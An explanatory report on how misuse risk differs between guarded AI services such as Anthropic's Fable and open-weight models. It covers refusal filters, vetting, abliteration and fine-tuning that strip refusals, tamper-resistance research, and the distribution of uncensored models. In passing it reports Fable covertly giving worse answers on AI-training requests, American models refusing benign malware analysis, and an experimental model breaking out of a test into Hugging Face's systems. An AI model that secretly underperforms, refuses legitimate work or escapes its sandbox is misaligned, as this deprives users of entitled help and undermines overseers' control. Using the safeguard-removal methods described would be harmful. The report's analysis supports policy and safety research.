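# Permissive AI platforms and guarded frontier deployments: how their misuse risks differ

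## The safeguards of a guarded deployment and who controls them

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, program code or commands for other software. Its abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on a vast body of text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights as a file, so anyone with enough computing power can run, change and share the model. Models released this way are usually called open-weight models. Many people call them "open source", but Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls that term imprecise because the developers usually keep the training data and the code to themselves.

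How a developer releases a model matters because some people want to misuse it for hacking, fraud, surveillance or work on weapons. A guarded deployment is a model available only through a service whose operator trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, monitors accounts and can withdraw access. A permissive platform is a repository, host or service that offers models with those safeguards removed, switched off by default or left to the customer. The models may be similar in ability, but the two arrangements differ in who controls the safeguards.

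### One harmful request, layer by layer

Claude Fable, from the American company Anthropic, is a useful example of a guarded deployment because its safeguards can be separated from its abilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

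Suppose a Fable user asks for ransomware that antivirus software won't detect. Ransomware is a program that encrypts a company's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.

The first safeguard is refusal training. After the main training run, which gives a model its knowledge and skill, the developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, so the model tends to refuse such requests wherever it runs. Refusal training can still fail, because people find odd ways of phrasing a request, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway.

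Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check an exchange while it is under way and can stop it because of what the user asked or what the model has begun to write. According to SC Media, a first check in Fable 5, the June 2026 version, screened the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, for signs of misuse. If this check flagged an exchange, a classifier then determined whether to block it.

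When Fable blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Our would-be extortionist gains little from the switch, because the weaker models have filters too. They also blocked ransomware development by default under the rules that applied in July 2026, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

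What the filters should catch is a harder question than it looks, since attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, or do a great deal of harm. Ransomware is on this list, and so are other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and ways around antivirus software.
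- High-risk dual uses are dangerous but also part of a security professional's ordinary work, such as breaking into a client's network to test it (penetration testing) or writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw.
- Low-risk dual uses lean towards defence. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and taking malware apart to see how it works.

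The important distinction is between prohibited uses and high-risk dual use. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it blocks them because real attacks so often involve them. High-risk dual-use requests can be criminal or legitimate, depending on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. A filter cannot determine either fact from the text of a request, so Fable blocks these requests from the general public, and Anthropic handles legitimate ones by vetting the person making them.

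The filters also stop many harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets them with a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate would have been far higher for a biologist than for a novelist, because at that point Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

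The operator can keep changing what its safeguards block. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September 2026 that Fable could now search for software vulnerabilities, though requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still went to the Opus models. It also reported that the biology filter raised 85% fewer false alarms on elementary and medical questions than at launch. Fable 5.2 followed two months later and produced about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. All these figures are the company's own, and a fall in blocks alone doesn't show whether the filter became more precise or looser.

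### Watching accounts and vetting users

A patient attacker can split a malicious project into ordinary programming tasks, asking for an encryption routine on Monday, a script that walks through folders on Tuesday and a payment page on Wednesday. The pattern is hard to spot without looking at the account over time, which is why Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable. Because business customers disliked this requirement, Anthropic developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves data storage and, by default, any human review from Anthropic to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention at all.

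There is evidence that an operator can detect misuse through monitoring and act on it. Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that ranged from influence campaigns and scams to conventional weapons, nearly all of them on its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* adds that the company banned the accounts behind five cases of worrying biological research. Neither report shows how much misuse the company missed.

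Penetration testers whom the filter blocks can apply for vetted access. The operator checks an applicant's identity and work, then relaxes some of the filters for that account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three tiers.

Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access allows authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and is only available to organisations, for up to 75 users. Applicants need evidence such as a testing accreditation or staff with recognised certificates, plus background checks and controls on their own devices. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems like power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

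No tier permits extortion or mass destruction of data, so the ransomware request fails at every tier. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Vetting disadvantages applicants who do not fit the expected categories. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that special access is much harder to get for academics who study offensive capabilities than for those who work on defence. Academics who study offence can use open models instead.

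### Withdrawal and repair

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way of prompting it that got past the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

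The flaw may not have justified this response. When Anthropic tested weaker models, all of them could write the same demonstration exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. By that account, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, meaning it added almost nothing to their existing options. The episode still shows how much control an operator has over a guarded deployment. One company could withdraw a model from all its users at once, and less than three weeks later every user had the repaired version, whether they wanted the repair or not. The government only had to give an order to the operator, without finding any of the users.

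Anthropic expects to keep repairing its safeguards because it thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. Before launch, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic aims to make such attacks take enough time and resources that it can notice them before anyone uses them at scale.

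Most of a guarded deployment's safeguards depend on the weights not being stolen. A risk report Anthropic published in early 2026 lists weight security among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls. A stolen copy of the model would still have its refusal training but none of the other safeguards.

### From closed service to home computer

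A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give others the file needed to run it. The developer may still run the model on its own website with whatever filters it likes, but users who dislike those filters can go elsewhere, often to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. A provider can add its own filters or offer them as a setting. Under the second policy, called opt-in safety, safeguards apply only if the user or customer turns them on. Some hosts, including Venice.ai, go further and sell uncensored or lightly filtered access as a feature. Users can also download the files from public repositories such as Hugging Face and run the model on a computer at home.

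The table sets out the typical position in each case. Individual companies vary.

| Arrangement | Refusal training | Filters on requests and answers | Account monitoring | Who can switch safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Yes | Yes, of varying strictness | Yes | The operator |
| Developer hosting its own open-weight model | Usually | If the developer adds them | Possible | The developer on its own service; anyone on a downloaded copy |
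| Third-party inference provider | Whatever is in the weights | If the provider adds them; may be opt-in | Possible, if the provider keeps records | The provider, and the customer where safety is opt-in |
| Host selling uncensored models | Weak or absent | Few or none | Possible, but may run against what the host sells | The host, before the customer arrives |
| Public repository | Whatever the uploader left in | None on use after download | Of uploads and downloads only | Any uploader or downloader |
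| Local computer | Whatever is in the file, until the user changes it | Only what the user installs | None | The user |

The middle rows carry a lot of traffic, though they are easy to overlook in an argument about "open against closed". Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, measured by volume of text, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. People who use open-weight models this way still send their requests to a server whose operator could in principle filter or log them.

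Who runs a model affects whether anyone besides the user can see misuse. A closed operator can review an account's history, and an inference provider can do so if it keeps one, but a model on a home computer leaves no record with anyone except its user.

Services and repositories also differ in whether anyone can revoke access. A service can ban an account, but banned users come back. Anthropic describes thousands of fake accounts used for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on Claude's answers. Still, a ban causes the attacker some trouble. A repository can delete a file from its own pages, but every copy that people have already downloaded keeps working.

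The last safeguard is the ability to repair a flaw in the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, and well-meaning users will probably adopt it, but people who liked the flaw will keep the old file. Fable's users could not keep the old version in July.

The operator of a centrally controlled model can also use that control for purposes that users would reject. When Fable 5 came out, it gave worse answers to people who wanted help with training advanced language models, without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry, after which Anthropic agreed to send such requests to Opus 4.8 openly. People who run a model on their own machines do not have to worry that someone else will suddenly change it.

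Closed models aren't always strict, either. Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, so Fable shows what an operator can do but is a poor guide to typical practice. Anthropic noted at Fable's launch that its own Opus 4.6, which is equally closed, has no safeguards that block cyber requests.

Open-weight models commonly come with refusal training. An uncensored model is one that someone has deliberately changed to stop it refusing, for instance by abliteration, which edits the weights directly. A person who turns to an open model because a closed one refused may have a good reason. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, they refused to analyse some of the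 malicious code. That analysis was a benign use by the standard of Anthropic's July list. Hugging Face completed the investigation with a Chinese open-weight model.

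## Why refusals can be removed from open weights, and what resists removal

Abliteration and similar changes work because refusal training leaves most of a model unchanged. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining (the main training run) as giving a model abilities almost indiscriminately, while later training only brings them out in a form people can use. A model that declines to discuss nerve agents therefore still has the chemistry in its weights, and refusal training has only made it unlikely to give the answer.

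While a model processes a request, its activations form patterns that affect what it writes next. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in open-weight chat models depends on just one of these patterns. With that pattern removed, a model stops refusing but keeps most of its other abilities.

Refusals can even weaken by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a range of open-weight models further on harmless material and found that the models then answered more harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that trains a model on its own customer emails could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

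### How people change a model, and what it takes

A change to the weights is permanent, and anyone who downloads the changed file also gets the change, whereas a jailbreak has to work again in every conversation.

The oldest way to remove refusals is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. By 2023 hobbyists were publishing uncensored models they had fine-tuned on conversations with the refusals taken out. Abliteration stops the refusal pattern from forming, without further training. People also merge models, combining the weights of several into one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists merging among the changes that can damage a model's safety, along with some compression methods that let large models run on small computers.

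Removing refusals used to take time and expertise. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says it once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. An automated tool that became popular in early 2026 can remove refusals in a few minutes, and its users don't need to understand how abliteration works.

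The largest open-weight models won't run on a $400 laptop, though. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. But one such group can publish its altered copy for everyone else to download. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones, so developers can't count on better models to solve the problem.

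### What removal costs the model

One might expect such a crude edit to damage the rest of the model. Mostly it doesn't.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) concerns a legitimate reason for removing refusals. Courts need models that will translate and summarise accounts of crimes without refusing or toning them down. After abliteration, the share of summaries that softened the material fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following moved by at most one point, but the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the popular answer is wrong, fell by 7.1 points. Safety declined much more, with the edited model complying with 55.5% of harmful test requests, up from 14.5%.

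An abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, shows much the same pattern. It scores 83.8% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, against 84.4% for the original, but about six to seven points lower on TruthfulQA. The reason for the TruthfulQA drop is unclear, but the edit may make a model more agreeable and so more likely to repeat what most people believe.

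Fafuła, an independent researcher, looked for side effects of abliteration in a task unrelated to refusals. The study used two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, along with abliterated versions of both. Given identical briefings, the models predicted whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall over the coming week, making 21,600 decisions in total. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect.

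The abliterated models predicted a market rise more often than their originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both also used fewer words of doubt when describing the weaknesses of their own decisions. Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly, while Qwen's clearly rose. None of the versions had any real skill at predicting the market.

Fafuła tested edited models from a single publisher, on one kind of task and only in Polish. The optimism might also be part of a broader positivity unrelated to finance. That would fit the drop in truthfulness, though two sets of results from different models and methods are a weak basis for a general rule. These side effects matter mainly to people who let an abliterated model make decisions for them. They do little to limit misuse, because a criminal who wants instructions still gets a model that retains almost all of the original's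 knowledge.

### Making refusals harder to remove

The obvious defence is to make refusals harder to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, many of which add a training stage that simulates tampering and teaches the model to keep refusing despite it.

The developers of these methods often report that the methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands, or tens of thousands, of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps in tests by independent researchers. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.

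Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models in the same way, using nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models carried a published defence. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a model that answers any request but has lost its knowledge is no use to an attacker. Every model gave way to at least one attack. Most of the models were small, but in preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) resisted no better.

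The defence that reduced harmful answers most in the worst case also did the most damage to the model's general performance. The protected model scored about 18% on the general test, against about 45% without protection, though part of the gap arose because it stopped following the required answer format. Some defences did help against a deliberately weakened attack, and several of their designers had planned for weaker attacks. That may explain part of the gap between the designers' results and everyone else's. Resistance to weaker attacks doesn't help a developer much, because an attacker with the weights can try as many methods as he likes.

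Developers can also spread caution throughout pretraining instead of adding it at the end. The Safety Pretraining project did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model by filtering out unsafe text, rewriting some of it as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful passages and adding examples of refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) abliterated versions of the model with different combinations of these methods and tested each on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

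The version with the full mixture resisted the edit best and still refused most of the harmful prompts. A version with only filtered and rewritten text refused the most before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The full mixture probably resisted better because it ties caution to many different features of the model, so removing one pattern no longer removes all of the caution.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. It covered a single simple edit, which had no effect on a standard Qwen3 model, although others have abliterated Qwen3 models successfully (Fafuła's was one). Further training is a harder test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the same Safety Pretraining project in *Deep Ignorance*, and the filtered versions did not consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones.

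### Leaving the knowledge out

Making refusals harder to remove leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the training data to try to keep the model from learning it.

The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A keyword check cleared more than 90% of documents. The stricter filter discarded every document with two or more suspicious terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. In the other version, for the final stage of training, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and restored roughly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

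The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on virology, genetic engineering and related topics, which are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the most demanding format, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

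The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times what defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke those defences, but it did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

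Computing costs alone are clearly not enough to protect this filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing it would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

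The main obstacle would be getting the dangerous text. The harmless stand-in documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier this is. It probably depends on the attacker, since a lone amateur would struggle to compile an expert collection on pathogens, while a state laboratory might already have one.

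Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. The effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning the models on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability, and doing so for the largest model cost about $80 in computing time.

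Better filtering of training data may make the removed knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The token-filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which addresses the reasonable worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise questions it should refuse.

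In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the pretraining data. At intervals during pretraining, they trained the model in reverse on some of these texts, making it worse at predicting them. For a model of about one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing ability as after filtering alone. General ability fell slightly, with a somewhat larger drop in biology, which overlaps with medicine.

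The factor of 20 is small in absolute terms. It meant about 2 million tokens instead of 100,000, or roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. In the longest attacks, the model also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions. The advantage grew with model size, so the method could become more useful at larger scales, but nobody has shown that it works on a leading model or a truly dangerous subject.

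Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that concentrate a dangerous ability in a small part of the weights, so that the developer can delete that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and still offer the complete one to trusted users. So far researchers have shown this only with small models.

### What filtering cannot stop

A model can use a fact it wasn't trained on if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped them from using the abstracts. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

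This matters because models increasingly search the web themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little and filtering would still block the help that matters most. This argument is incomplete. Experts are better than novices at finding and interpreting technical information, and a model with technical knowledge may have the same advantage over one without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If the advantage is large, filtering keeps much of its value even when the model can look information up.

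Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. By that reasoning, filtering could make a model less useful for work on pathogens but would do little about scams or harassment, which require no rare facts. Hacking is a difficult case in between because attack and defence overlap.

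The details of the filter also matter. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much they filtered or how, which makes it hard to learn from failures. O'Brien and colleagues did publish one of their failures. They tried teaching a model false biology in addition to filtering, and the model often scored higher on the test of dangerous knowledge.

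### Testing and delaying a release

No defence reliably survives tampering, so a developer that wants to publish weights has to consider what the model could do without its safeguards. The developer can test this directly by removing the safeguards in-house before release, trying to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, and comparing them with what people can already get elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues consider such testing a necessary step for open-weight release. Their framework, which the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, allows full publication only if even uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions would pose a broadly acceptable risk. It recommends a restricted or gradual release for riskier models, and withholding models that cross a red line until the developer has reassessed them. The framework is voluntary. When Casper and colleagues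 surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

A test like this shows only what the testers managed to extract, and someone with a better method or better data may get more. The result also applies only to one model at one time. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding a small and acceptable risk, can add up to a large one.

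Instead of publishing a model in full, developers can also release it to vetted researchers first, or keep part of it on their own servers and give users the rest. Splitting the model slows it down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation is even less practical, because current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters and leading models have far more.

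Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time, it tested and strengthened the safeguards while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia is not disinterested, since it later worked with Z.ai on the framework. The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, not of testing against tampering.

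Z.ai described screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded file, and people can attack it with any of the methods above. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, but that probably couldn't restrict someone running the model on their own machine.

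The delay could still give defenders a head start, since Z.ai's partners had the model before the public did. But the company acknowledged that once it released the weights, it could not control how people changed or used them.

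## How uncensored models are copied and distributed

By early October 2026, a Hugging Face user had already published an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and advertised it for offensive hacking, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face took that version down, but in November the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. How much such a removal achieves depends on how many people have already copied the model and where they have put the copies.

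*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this copying. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. It found 17,727 repositories, each usually holding the files for one model, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and excluded 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 date from January 2024 to early March 2026 and include 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. Most of the rest are merged models.

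Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. A keyword search also misses uncensored models whose uploaders don't describe them that way. The figures are more reliable for rough proportions than for exact totals.

### From the developer to the application

One model, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, went through every stage. The French company Mistral published the original 24-billion-parameter model. Venice.ai then commissioned a producer (10a Labs' term for someone who removes a model's refusals). The producer, who had created the popular Dolphin family of uncensored models, used both fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights.

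The result was still too large for most home computers. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 24 billion parameters take up about 48 gigabytes, while a mid-range graphics card has 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Redistributors therefore store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs about 12 gigabytes plus some overhead, so it fits on such a card.

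Quantization compresses a model and makes it somewhat less accurate, but it doesn't restore the refusals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tested 12 compressed uncensored models and found that they answered harmful prompts nearly as often as the models they came from. Redistributors made 73 compressed copies of the Venice model, in formats suited to different hardware.

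Many users get their models through a registry such as Ollama, which comes with a program for running models at home. A single command downloads a listed model and starts it. Programmers can build the same command into an application without knowing how the model was made. 10a Labs found 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used either Venice's service or its Dolphin model.

Redistributors take uncensored models that producers have posted publicly. Most of these models were not commissioned, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Only 24% of producers also redistribute. The largest redistributor, an account called mradermacher, takes requests from the public and converts models with a partly automated system. Third-party copies can be easier to get than the developer's own files, because some developers require a login and many people who repost their models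 don't.

### Many producers and a few large redistributors

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, and 61% of them had published just one. Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and mradermacher alone made 2,905. One of the other two describes itself as part of mradermacher's team, so the three accounts may be two groups.

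Production jumped after Heretic, the automated tool that can remove refusals in minutes, appeared in late 2025. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before it appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. People who used Heretic were also more likely to make a second model than people who used fine-tuning.

Heretic probably caused much of this increase, but the models made with it don't account for the whole rise. They made up a little over half of the new originals, or roughly 180 a month. Other or unstated methods produced more than 150 a month, still well above the old average. Some of the unlabelled models may also have been made with Heretic, since 21% of all originals show no sign of how they were made. The timing also points to Heretic, because Sokhansanj had seen the growth in new uncensored models slow shortly before the tool came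 out.

An increase in the number of uncensored models does not necessarily lead to more use. Applications built on these models started multiplying in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed, and 10a Labs links that growth to Ollama making the models easier to install.

Chinese base models account for 38% of the uncensored repositories and Western ones for 57%. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family makes up four fifths of the Chinese total. 10a Labs thinks producers choose Qwen because it is popular and easy to get, and nothing in the figures suggests that Chinese models are easier to uncensor. Several of the most prolific producers still work mainly with Western models.

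### What a takedown removes

If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals, the 8,164 compressed copies would remain, about 70% of the combined total. Each original has an average of 2.4 such copies.

The number of copies per original varies widely, and the models people most want have the most copies. The producer huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them, an average of more than nine each. Deleting everything huihui-ai had posted would leave about 90% of these originals and copies in place. Some obscure originals probably have no copies, and a takedown could remove them from public view entirely.

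Targeting redistributors looks more efficient than targeting producers. The three largest redistributors hold about 4,200 copies, more than all the originals from over a thousand producers. For this reason, 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain.

But deleting those copies would still leave 64% of the combined total, including every original, and anyone could compress the originals again. The tools are free, and Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts a service that does the conversion. The loss would inconvenience users who rely on a large, regular supplier and might deter some of them, but a new supplier would not find it hard to replace the copies.

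The effect of removing copies has been partly tested once. Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, along with 936 compressed copies, or 11% of the total. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. 10a Labs reports that the models remain available as copies elsewhere, but not how many do or how quickly replacements appeared. Those figures would be a much better measure of a takedown's value than the average number of copies.

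Hugging Face also can't delete files from other sites. Lin and colleagues searched five other model platforms and found 33% of the uncensored models in their study on at least one of them. ModelScope, a Chinese platform, had 1,670, even though Sokhansanj describes access to uncensored models there as regulated by the government. Some enthusiasts are preparing for removals. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only file-sharing archive in which 23 of the 33 models listed at the end of November were abliterated.

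### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the number of uncensored models vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories, and Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models. WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

| Source | Number | Counted up to | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any |
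| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Text models that matched a list of keywords, including compressed copies |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and harmful datasets accepted by GPT-5 |
| WYSU | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated |

Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which also matches models that people trained to play characters without trying to remove refusals. Sokhansanj then filtered out image generators and other unrelated kinds of model, but this filter didn't test whether a role-play model was uncensored. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to make that judgement and collected data for another six months, which included the surge after Heretic.

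Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they knew were uncensored, mapped which models and training datasets other models were built from, and trained a program to infer which of the rest were uncensored. Because this method doesn't depend on labels, it can catch an uncensored model whose description doesn't mention refusals. The researchers also ran 84 of the models they identified and judged all of them uncensored.

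Their definition, however, covers any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral itself released without safeguards. Counting such models makes sense for studying what criminals can use, but it exaggerates how many models people have deliberately altered.

WYSU's figure covers only one method of removing refusals. Stokel-Walker gives a similar figure for July 2026 of more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Both figures are more recent than 10a Labs' total but well below it, probably because many uploaders don't use these tags.

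Excluding compressed copies removes most of the disagreement between the two counts. About three quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found are compressed, which leaves roughly 2,950, close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. The match is partly luck, since the two studies cover different periods and use different definitions, but a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026 is a reasonable estimate. Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models of all kinds in September 2025.

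### What downloads show about use

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models. The number of users could be much smaller, because Hugging Face doesn't merge repeated downloads by the same user. Someone who loads a model onto a newly rented cloud server every morning adds a download each day. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

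Broad definitions inflate the totals further. The average in Lin and colleagues' data implies about 180 million downloads in total. About 73 million of these were for seven ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, so they are weak evidence of demand for models with their refusals removed.

Uploaders may also be able to fake popularity. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a malicious repository that showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The number was probably inflated to make the repository look trustworthy.

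Other errors make the count too low. Hugging Face hides or doesn't track downloads for some repositories, and Sokhansanj had no figure for nearly 10% of the uncensored ones. The count also leaves out copies that people get from friends or other sites. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download.

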